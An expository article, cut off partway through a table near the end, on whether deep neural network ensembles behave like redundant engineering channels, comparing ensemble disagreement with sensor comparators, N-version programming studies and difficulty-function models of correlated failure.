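# Deep ensembles as redundant channels, and the confident errors their members share

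## Redundant channels and deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks that a developer trains separately on the same data for the same task, usually changing only the random seed. The developer then averages the networks' outputs, which tends to improve accuracy, or compares them and treats disagreement as a reason to distrust the answer. Safety engineers have long done something similar with hardware, installing two or three components that do the same job so that one can compensate for another's failure or reveal it. This similarity does not by itself justify applying the engineers' reliability calculations to ensembles.

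Researchers dispute whether the idea of redundant channels applies to deep ensembles. Disagreement within an ensemble does flag many wrong answers, so it appears to work as a detector. But reliability engineers have long known that duplicates of one design tend to fail in the same circumstances, and networks trained on the same data may be close to duplicates. Some researchers accept this objection and try to build differences into the networks on purpose. The central concern is an input on which every network gives the same wrong answer with high confidence, because comparing their outputs then reveals no error.

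### Voting, comparison and independence

Engineers call each of the duplicated components a channel. An airliner's angle-of-attack sensors are an example. Each is a small vane on the fuselage that measures the angle of the oncoming air, which the flight computers use to estimate how near the aircraft is to a stall. The Boeing 737 has two. According to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*, the pilots' displays show the message AOA DISAGREE when the left and right values differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. A rule of this kind is called a comparator. The 10° and ten-second limits are compromises, because tighter limits would catch smaller faults but raise more false alarms. A faulty sensor on one 737 set off alerts during take-off on 7 February 2018 and again the next day, when the crew turned back. The French accident investigation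 agency, BEA, recorded no damage in *Dysfunction of AOA sensor, alerts during take-off* (2020).

Comparing channels can detect a fault but not correct it, and with only two channels, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. *Mitigating potential deviations*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, describes an experimental self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a laser scanner and a stereo camera. A majority vote was impossible with two instruments, so the designers trusted the laser and used the camera to check it.

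A third channel makes voting possible. The system takes the majority or middle value and carries on, which masks the fault. But Avizienis et al. warn in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* that masking can hide a gradual loss of redundancy until none is left, which is why practical designs usually pair it with detection.

Both uses depend on the channels not failing together. Suppose that each of two channels is wrong 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are wrong once in 10,000 occasions. If a tenth of each channel's failures instead come from a cause that affects both at once, the joint failure rate is a little over one in 1,000, about eleven times as high, although neither channel has become less reliable. Bloomfield and colleagues advise engineers not to assume independence and to look for experimental data on how failures correlate. They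 add that when channels are compared, it also matters whether simultaneous failures are identical, because two channels that are wrong in different ways still disagree.

The grounds for expecting redundant channels to fail independently depend on the type of fault. Avizienis et al. accept channels of identical design as a defence against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Identical channels do not protect against a design fault that the same input triggers every time, because every channel contains that fault. For such faults, Avizienis et al. call for separate designs.

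### Failing together and failing silently

Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines two terms that people often confuse. Electropedia's *common cause failures* (2015) covers failures of several items, otherwise thought independent, that result from a single cause. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) covers failures of different items in the same mode, whatever the causes. Usage is not settled, and Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency, is narrower, requiring both the same mode and a single cause. Channels that fail in the same way at the same time defeat a comparator whatever the cause, so this is the useful sense of common-mode failure. Avizienis et al. also tie the term to detection, attributing common-mode failures to "similar errors", which the detection mechanism in use cannot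 tell apart.

The aircraft sensors show how this happens. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a check flight stalled and fell into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. Water from rinsing had entered angle-of-attack sensors and frozen, blocking them without the crew's knowledge, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The crew were also flying low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude, so the sensors were one factor among several. Sensors 1 and 2 had stopped at 4.2° and 3.8°, according to an excerpt from the official report on the aviation site Code7700. A comparator with a ten-degree threshold, like the 737's, would not have flagged the 0.4° difference.

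Voting can miss a fault that channels share, and it can also reject a channel that doesn't share it. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when sensor 1 stuck at 4.2° and, a minute later, sensor 2 stuck at 4.6° (Aviation Safety Network, *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*). The flight control system had already rejected the third air data unit, which had its own sensor (*A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*), so the two frozen channels had in effect outvoted it. The stall protection then activated as the aircraft's Mach number rose, and the crew had to regain control. The incident helped prompt the European aviation regulator, EASA, to order sensor replacements in *Navigation* (2015).

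In machine learning, a silent failure is a wrong output that raises no alarm. In dependability engineering, Avizienis et al. use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, and call a wrong output without a warning an "unsignaled failure". Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) use the machine-learning sense in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, and divide the task of avoiding silent failures into making fewer errors and detecting those that remain. For detection, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) compared confidence scores on four biomedical tasks in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* and found none that reliably prevented silent failures.

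Engineers record such risks in a failure mode and effects analysis, a worksheet that lists how each part of a system can fail, why, and with what consequences. They rate each failure for its severity, its likelihood and the chance of detecting it. An ensemble's alarm counts toward the detection rating.

### Training, averaging and comparing an ensemble

The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It starts from an ordinary network that outputs a probability for each class. The training loss has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that a network can do no better on average than to output the true probabilities; the usual cross-entropy loss qualifies. The developer starts M copies of the network from different random weights, five by default, and trains each on the entire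 training set in its own random order. The copies exchange nothing during training and can run in parallel. (The original recipe also offers adversarial training, on slightly perturbed inputs, as an optional extra.) For a new input x, the ensemble's answer is the plain average of the M members' probabilities:

p̄(y | x) = (1/M) · [p₁(y | x) + … + p_M(y | x)]

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues deliberately gave every member the same training data. They also tried bagging, an older way to make members differ, in which each network gets its own random resample of the training set, but performance fell. A resample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks generally do better with more data. The recipe therefore gains accuracy by training all members on the same set, which is the kind of sharing that worries reliability engineers.

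Averaging the predictions of several networks improves accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single network's first guess was wrong on 22.2% of images. Averaging five networks reduced the error to 19.1%, and averaging ten reduced it to 18.7%. Ensembles still commonly have five members. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) attribute this limit to the computing resources required, which grow in proportion to the number of members while the returns diminish.

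The engineering terms apply almost directly to deep ensembles. Each member is a channel, and averaging serves as the vote, since a majority of good members can mask a bad one. The comparator is a rule that raises an alarm when a measure of disagreement exceeds a threshold. Jaeger and colleagues define failure detection in the same form with the sign reversed, so that the system withholds any answer whose confidence score g(x) falls below a threshold τ. The training data are a potential common cause of failure, because a mislabelled class or a kind of input that nobody collected affects every member at once. A shared architecture can also be a common cause.

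The analogy with redundant channels is imperfect because a trained network does not break down over time as a sensor does when it freezes. The network stays the same and fails when it receives an input that it would always have gotten wrong. Avizienis et al. would class this as a reproducible development fault, a kind for which they call for separate designs. Researchers disagree about how far training with a new random seed amounts to a separate design. The disagreement can be expressed mathematically using the difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a freshly trained network fails on input x.

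### Measures of disagreement

The simplest measure counts differing labels. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, define the disagreement rate of two networks h and h′ as the probability that their predicted labels differ on an input X drawn from the distribution of interest:

Dis(h, h′) = P[h(X) ≠ h′(X)]

The disagreement rate between two networks can be computed without knowing the right answers. If each network has error rate ε, the disagreement rate can lie anywhere from 0, when the two make identical errors, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input. For example, two members that are each wrong on 4 inputs in 100 may disagree on 8 of the 100, in which case the comparator detects every error, or on none, in which case it detects no errors. In a problem with only two classes, if both networks are wrong on a share b of the inputs, they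 disagree on exactly 2(ε − b). Every joint error therefore lowers the disagreement rate, and the comparator doesn't detect it.

Detection coverage is the share of wrong outputs that raise an alarm. In the literature on classifiers that may decline to answer, "coverage" instead means the share of inputs the classifier answers, correctly or not.

Labels throw away the members' confidence. A finer measure uses entropy, which for a probability distribution p is H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the classes. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when all the probability sits on one class, and for two classes its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, when the probabilities are equal. As Gillis and Trappenberg set it out, the entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

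H(p̄) = (1/M) · [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] + I

total entropy = mean member entropy + mutual information

The mean member entropy measures how unsure the members are individually. By convention, it represents aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data that more examples would not remove. The mutual information I is the remainder. It is zero when all members output the same probabilities, grows as they diverge, and is taken to represent epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure disagreement by summing the members' Kullback–Leibler divergences from the average prediction. This divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another, and the sum equals M times I. For numerical predictions, the variance of the members' means serves the same purpose as I.

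Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either depending on the model class and its inputs. Mutual information also has a more basic limitation for detection: it measures how much the members differ from one another, and its formula doesn't include the true answer.

### Two members, two classes

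The table illustrates the arithmetic with four pairs of outputs from two members. Each member gives a probability for class 1 and class 2, and entropies are in nats.

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
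| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

When two members output (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95), both are confident but they disagree. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's output has an entropy of 0.199 nats, so the difference is about 0.49 nats. A comparator with a threshold of, for example, 0.3 nats correctly raises an alarm, because one of the two members must be wrong.

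Two outputs of (0.5, 0.5) have the same average and total entropy as the flat contradiction, but there is no disagreement, because both members give the two classes equal probability. A comparator on mutual information would not flag this case. A separate check on total entropy would, but it could not distinguish the case from the contradiction, because both have the same averaged output.

When two members predict (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), their labels differ, so the disagreement rate counts this as a full disagreement, but the mutual information is only 0.02. Gillis and Trappenberg report a related criticism, that mutual information can stay low when members' predictions are spread out but distinct. The choice of measure therefore affects which inputs raise an alarm, in addition to the choice of threshold.

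In the remaining case, both members output (0.95, 0.05). If the true class is 1, both are right and the operator wants no warning. If the true class is 2, the members share a confident error, and the operator gets no warning because disagreement is zero and total entropy is low. The outputs are the same in both situations, so no threshold or other formula that uses only these outputs can tell them apart. Adding three more members with the same output would not help.

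The members of an ensemble can agree on an input that none of them can classify correctly. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this when they showed letters to an ensemble they had trained on handwritten digits. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

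## The case for counting ensemble disagreement as detection

The letter I was the extreme case in that experiment. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found more disagreement on letters that looked less like digits, and this pattern makes disagreement attractive as a warning signal. Its supporters argue that members differ little on inputs close to the training examples because every member has to fit those same examples. Far from the examples, the training loss does not constrain the answer, so each member's output depends largely on its random starting weights. Disagreement should therefore mark inputs whose answers the training data do not determine. For the underlying mechanism, Gillis and Trappenberg cite Fort et al., who found that networks with different seeds settle into separate regions of low loss, with barriers of high loss between them.

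If this is right, a developer can get detection by training the same network with different seeds, although each extra member takes computing time. The developer doesn't have to predict which unfamiliar inputs the system will meet, collect examples of failures, or pay a second team to design a different network.

The argument also doesn't require members to fail independently, because a comparator only needs at least one member to give a different answer when the ensemble is wrong. Jaß and Thomas (2025) state the strongest form of the inference in *Using N-Version Architectures for Railway Segmentation with Deep Neural Networks*, which is that if several complex networks agree about a complex scene, their answer is very probably correct.

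### Tests on unfamiliar and corrupted inputs

In a small experiment, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted networks to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³ and compared the predictions with the true curve. Using five networks improved the uncertainty estimates, especially far from the 20 points. But when the networks gave only point predictions, the spread of those predictions was a worse guide to the error than a variance that each network learned to predict. Their published method therefore uses both, adding the average of the members' predicted variances to the variance of their means.

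In their main test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and measured the entropy of the averaged prediction on digits and on letters. As they added members, the entropy stayed low on digits and rose on letters. Adding members doesn't raise the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, so the rise must come from the mutual information term, which measures disagreement among members. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and when they trained on dogs and tested on other ImageNet categories.

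They then mixed digits with letters and kept only the predictions above a confidence threshold, as an operator might when passing doubtful cases to a person. They compared the ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random units switched off and averages the results. Dropout made many confident errors even at high thresholds, while the ensembles made far fewer.

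Inputs in real use are often degraded versions of familiar ones rather than entirely unfamiliar. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this case in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* with ensembles of ten networks. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. This gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. They compared the ensembles with alternatives including dropout and temperature scaling, which adjusts a single network's confidence by a factor fitted on clean data.

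The table gives their results for expected calibration error, the average gap between a method's confidence and its accuracy. Predictions with 90% confidence that are right 70% of the time have a gap of 0.20. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the corrupted test sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
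| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ensembles had the clearest advantage on the corruptions that hurt calibration most. Extra capacity doesn't seem to explain this advantage, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under medium or heavy corruption. Most of the gain came from the first five members, though Ovadia and colleagues still saw some improvement with up to 50.

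The advantage did not extend to every task. On a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, where the shift consisted of randomly replaced category codes, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, compared with 0.097 for the single network. In a harder task, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unseen classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct.

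These results are only indirect evidence about disagreement, because Ovadia and colleagues scored the ensemble's averaged prediction. Good calibration is also not enough for detection, because it lets an operator estimate how many answers at a given confidence are wrong, but not identify which ones.

### The ranking in 2026

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for estimating uncertainty in deep learning. Ensembles are the only method they rate high for both calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs. But the rating is partly circular, because they define "high" as comparable to deep ensembles. It also adds little independent evidence, because it relies on two benchmarks from 2019 and 2020, one of which is the study by Ovadia and colleagues.

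Gillis and Trappenberg's low rating of BatchEnsemble on both counts is more informative. The method uses fewer computing resources than a full ensemble. Its members share a set of weights, with small individual adjustments, and end up computing nearly the same function. Supporters of counting disagreement as detection would expect the low rating, since the method keeps the number of members but loses most of the differences between them.

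But in the survey, the ensembles' advantage narrows once developers calibrate the individual networks properly, and Abe et al. found that much of the benefit is available with fewer resources. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe a single network, SNGP, that matches an ensemble on calibration and on detecting unfamiliar inputs. It does this by making its uncertainty depend on an input's distance from the training data. Developers can therefore get this kind of warning without a second channel.

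### Measuring overlap between errors

The safety-engineering version of the argument comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification so that one program can cover another's mistakes. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, applied the idea to trained models. Let S be the set of all inputs, and let E₁ and E₂ be the inputs on which models 1 and 2 are wrong. Their error rates are f₁ = |E₁|/|S| and f₂ = |E₂|/|S|. Machida defines the overlap between their errors as:

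α = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / min(|E₁|, |E₂|)

An overlap of 0 means that the models are never wrong together. An overlap of 1 means that every error of the more accurate model is also an error of the other. The probability that both are wrong on the same input follows directly:

P(both wrong) = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |S| = α · min(f₁, f₂)

Suppose both models have an error rate of 20%. With α = 1, both are wrong on 20% of inputs and the second model adds nothing. With α = 0.5, both are wrong on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%, so α would be 0.2. In general, when errors are independent, α equals the larger of the two error rates.

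The formula doesn't assume independence, so the standard objection to multiplying failure rates doesn't apply to it. It restates a measured overlap, so its result is only as reliable as the test data used to estimate α.

Machida treats the two-model system as failing only when both models are wrong. This is optimistic, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is right. For detection, though, the formula is slightly pessimistic, because a comparator raises an alarm whenever the models disagree, including when both are wrong in different ways. Detection coverage for the more accurate model's errors is therefore at least 1 − α.

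Machida's analysis also covers models that receive different inputs, such as images from two cameras. If a model has a 20% error rate and repeats 40% of its errors on the second image, both answers are wrong 8% of the time. A standard deep ensemble gives every member the same input, so it lacks this source of difference.

*On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) measures the overlap in practice for three kinds of classifier trained on handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, a convolutional neural network made 109 errors. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, made 293, and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, made 296. The neural network and the random forest were both wrong on 82 images, an overlap of 0.75. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 3.

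Machida repeated the experiment with three neural networks of different architectures and ran both sets of models on Belgian traffic signs. The table below, calculated from the published error counts, shows how a simple comparator would have performed. The system uses the most accurate model's answer and raises an alarm whenever any of the three labels differ. The detection figures are minimums, since three wrong models may also disagree with one another.

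| Task and models | Errors of the most accurate model | Errors shared by all three | Errors detected, at least | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, three neural networks | 89 | 29 | 60 (67%) | 145 |
| Digits, three kinds of classifier | 109 | 66 | 43 (39%) | 330 |
| Signs, three neural networks | 130 | 64 | 66 (51%) | 191 |
| Signs, three kinds of classifier | 130 | 86 | 44 (34%) | 351 |

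On these tasks, comparing the classifiers' outputs caught between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but false alarms outnumbered true ones in every case. The alarm rate was about 2% for the three networks on digits and about 10% for the three networks on signs. Whether these rates are tolerable depends on how disruptive an alarm is. Combining very different kinds of classifier did worse than combining neural networks, because the random forest and support vector machine made many more errors of their own and still repeated most of the neural network's errors.

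On the digits, Machida estimates that a majority vote among the three kinds of classifier is right 98.07% of the time, while the neural network alone was right 98.91% of the time. The two weaker models often outvoted it when it was correct. Comparing the three models' outputs could still expose at least 43 of the network's 109 errors. Machida concludes that diverse models are mainly useful for detecting errors, and that a three-way vote doesn't always improve reliability.

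This is probably the most direct support for counting disagreement as detection, but it comes from models that differ in architecture or in kind. The experiments did not include an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds, which could have a larger overlap.

### Trials on railways, faulty data and simulated roads

Jaß and Thomas built a track detector for driverless trains from three networks with different architectures. Each network labels every pixel in a forward-facing camera image as track or background. They used 15,519 images and kept 2,328 for testing, all from a Norwegian line. They scored each prediction as the overlap between the predicted and true track divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect prediction scores 1. A majority vote on each pixel beat the best of the three networks on 32% of test images and the middle one on almost 85%. These figures measure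 how well voting corrects errors.

To detect errors, Jaß and Thomas multiplied the confidence of the combined prediction by the average overlap between the three pairs of networks. If the result falls below 0.56, the train should slow down or stop. In one dark tunnel scene, one network found no track, with a confidence of 1.0, while the other two found part of it. A rule that always picks the most confident network chose the empty prediction. An empty prediction has no overlap with the other two, so only one of the three pairs can contribute and the adjusted confidence cannot exceed one-third. That is below the threshold, so the check would have caught an error that the single network's confidence did not reveal.

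The trial doesn't show how often this works. Jaß and Thomas don't report what share of bad predictions they caught, and average quality rose only slightly as they raised the threshold. They also chose the threshold using the test images, most of which they say showed simple scenes.

Another trial tested a cause of failure that all members share, faults in their training data. Chan, Narayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, deliberately mislabelled, duplicated or deleted part of the training data for three image datasets. They counted the test images that a network got right after clean training but wrong after faulty training. Ensembles that combined different architectures lost less accuracy than any single network, and a simple majority vote was usually enough.

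That result again concerns voting, but one of their examples involves detection. They trained seven networks on German traffic signs and tested them on a 70 km/h speed limit sign. With 30% of the training labels wrong, four networks still recognised the sign and won the vote. With 50% wrong, only three recognised it. The other four each chose a different wrong sign, so no answer had a majority and a comparator could have alerted the driver.

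The study's design favours this outcome. Chan and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random, which gives the networks no consistent mistake to learn. If annotators had regularly recorded one type of sign as another, every member would have learned the same error. The ensemble score also leaves out any test image that at least one of the cleanly trained networks got wrong, including those that all of them misread.

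Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, measured collisions in a driving simulator. Their car used up to three sizes of the object detector YOLOv5, and they corrupted some of the detectors by overwriting randomly chosen weights. The voter accepted a detection only if at least two detectors gave it the same label and nearly the same position. They ran each configuration ten times:

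| Detectors in use | Runs with a collision, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| One healthy | 0 |
| One corrupted | 9 |
| Two healthy | 0 |
| One healthy, one corrupted | 6 or 7 |
| Two corrupted | 9 |
| Three healthy | 0 |
| Two healthy, one corrupted | 0 |
| One healthy, two corrupted | 5 or 7 |
| Three corrupted | 8 |

Where the table gives two numbers, Wen and colleagues tested two combinations of detectors. When two of three detectors were healthy, the vote masked the corrupted one in every run. Systems with only two detectors worked more like a comparator, and their results show that an alarm is of little use without a safe response. When the two detectors disagreed, the voter produced no output, so the car kept its previous speed and course and often hit the vehicle ahead, although the disagreement could have been used to trigger the brakes.

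Wen and colleagues did not measure how many faulty detections the disagreement exposed. The faults they introduced resemble hardware damage that affects each channel separately, which engineers already trust redundancy to handle. The healthy detectors caused no collisions on the one short route tested, so the trial couldn't show what happens when healthy detectors all miss the same vehicle.

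## The case that members are not independent channels

Researchers who reject the analogy with redundant hardware worry most about channels that work properly but all miss the same vehicle. Duplicated software provides the simplest examples. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) describe the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket whose two inertial reference systems ran the same software on the same hardware. The backup unit detected a numerical overflow and shut down, and the active unit then did the same.

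The members of a deep ensemble are not identical copies. A more serious objection is that some inputs may be harder than others for nearly every programmer or nearly every training seed, so versions produced separately will tend to fail on the same inputs. This can happen even if the versions share no code and their makers never communicate.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

By the mid-1980s, engineers were running pairs of separately written programs and comparing their outputs. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways turned signals red when two programs disagreed. Reliability calculations for such systems generally assumed that the programs would fail independently.

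Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, with a different set for each program so that acceptance testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

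This produced 27 programs. Knight and Leveson ran each on one million random cases and compared its output with that of a reference program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a case as a failure if the program crashed or any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.07%, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases.

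To test independence, they calculated how often two or more programs should fail on the same case. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then:

P₀ = (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − p₂₇)

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

P₀ is the probability that no program fails, and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, the formula predicts about 127 cases with multiple failures. Knight and Leveson found 1,255, including two in which eight programs failed. That is about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

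The published counts also show roughly how well a comparator would have worked. On average, a pair of programs failed together on about 13 cases in a million, about 36 times the 0.36 expected if their failures had been independent. But each program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, so a second program chosen at random would have shared only about 2% of its failures, and a comparator would have caught the other 98%. Comparison can therefore detect most errors even when the assumption of independence is badly wrong.

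Pairs varied widely around this average. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, written in California, failed on every one of them.

Some of the shared failures came from the same misunderstanding. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°. More than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are simply harder than others, and the students gave similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble.

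### Objections to the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had introduced N-version programming with Liming Chen, criticised the experiment, as did three of his former students. They objected to the use of student programmers and to a development process they considered casual. They also argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a small program with a six-page specification left little room for different designs. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

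Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They argued that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments. Their specification was short because it left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, while the critics' 64-page specification dictated algorithms, making the designs more alike. They argued that more testing might not help, since the people who write the tests may overlook the same cases as the programmers. They also considered counting identical faults the wrong measure, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input.

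The critics had not tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led team that included one of them, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs developed with a method close to the one the critics preferred. According to Knight and Leveson, the team also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

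Another objection is more relevant to detection. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, complained that Knight and Leveson counted a system as failed when most of its programs failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. That is reasonable for a flight controller, which has to keep working. But a railway signal can safely turn red, so different wrong outputs are useful there because they raise an alarm. The 98% calculated above is therefore a minimum.

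The choice of problem may have exaggerated the effect. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop points out that the launch decision combines many conditions with OR operations, which can hide errors. Suppose an error in one condition affects the output only when all the other conditions are false, which happens on one input in ten. If two programs each make such an error independently with probability e, each fails visibly with probability 0.1e. Both fail visibly with probability 0.1e², ten times the 0.01e² expected if their visible failures were independent. Bishop estimates that this effect could make joint failures in the launch problem 10 to 100 times as common, a range that includes the observed factor of 36.

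However, the NASA task left little room for hiding errors in this way, and the programs' failures were still dependent. Bishop reports that a vote among three of the NASA programs still failed, on average, about a quarter as often as a single program.

The objection about students is harder to settle. Ashmore and colleagues still listed it as a weakness in 2023, because none of the main studies used software developed to aircraft standards, but they conclude that separate versions provide less benefit than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for very reliable systems, experiments cannot establish independence and the other arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it.

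### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why separately written programs would fail together. They imagine drawing programs at random from everything a population of programmers might write. The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on input x. Averaging θ over the inputs the system receives in use gives the mean failure rate of a program, p = E[θ].

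For a given input x, two programs drawn independently each fail with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs, and using the definition of variance, gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ)

By the same reasoning, the probability that M programs all fail is:

P(all M fail) = E[θ^M]

The independence calculation gives p² as the probability that two programs fail on the same input, omitting the variance in difficulty across inputs. A variance can't be negative, so on average the true probability is at least p². It equals p² only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

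Two coins can give correlated results without influencing each other. If each coin has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another, and the conditions are equally likely, each lands tails half the time overall. Independence would then predict two tails with probability 0.25. The true probability is (0.4² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.26, because both coins respond to the same condition.

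A low failure rate doesn't ensure independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, all programs are correct on the same 99% or so of inputs, and no more than 10% of programs fail on any other input. The mean failure rate is about 0.0002. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs in the example are harder than others, reaching that rate would take 17 programs.

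### Seeds as random draws

The model is an idealisation for programmers, because few projects choose their teams at random from a population. It fits much more closely when the members of an ensemble differ only in their seeds, because each seed is drawn at random and nothing else changes. Kirsch and Gal (2022) therefore treat the members as independent draws from one distribution of trained networks in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*.

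The members' training runs are independent, but their errors need not be. For example, a consistent labelling mistake makes θ(x), the probability that a randomly trained member gets input x wrong, high for the affected inputs whatever the seed.

The same reasoning may apply to AI-written software. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. Repeated samples from one model with one prompt would also be independent draws from a single distribution.

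Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives an average over all the ensembles that a recipe might produce. A particular pair of networks can share more or fewer errors than the formula predicts. The formula doesn't apply directly if the developer selects members because they disagree, or trains them with different recipes. Littlewood and Miller later showed that versions from different processes can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. An ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds can't do this on average, because its joint error rate is at least p².

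The variance of θ also determines the error correlation ρ, which is the correlation between the events "member 1 is wrong" and "member 2 is wrong". Each event has probability p and variance p(1 − p). Their covariance is the probability that both occur minus the product of their probabilities, or E[θ²] − p², which is Var(θ). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives:

ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p))

The correlation is 0 when all inputs are equally difficult. It is 1 when every input defeats either all networks or none, since the networks then make exactly the same errors. If member 1 is wrong, the probability that member 2 is also wrong is:

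E[θ²] / p = p + ρ(1 − p)

The published counts for Knight and Leveson's programs give a failure correlation ρ of only about 0.018. Because the programs rarely failed, even this small correlation made joint failures about 36 times as frequent as they would have been under independence. For a comparator, the probability that one program fails given that another has failed is more informative, and it was about 2% for these programs.

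### Five members with a 5% error rate

Suppose a developer uses the same recipe to train five networks to choose between two classes, and each is wrong on 5% of inputs. When all five are wrong, they must give the same wrong answer, so the comparator raises no alarm. The table shows how the result depends on the way difficulty varies across inputs. The last column gives the share of one member's errors that raise an alarm because at least one of the other four members is right.

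| Difficulty of the inputs | ρ | Two members both wrong | All five wrong | One member's errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 on every input | 0 | 0.25% | 0.00003% | over 99.99% |
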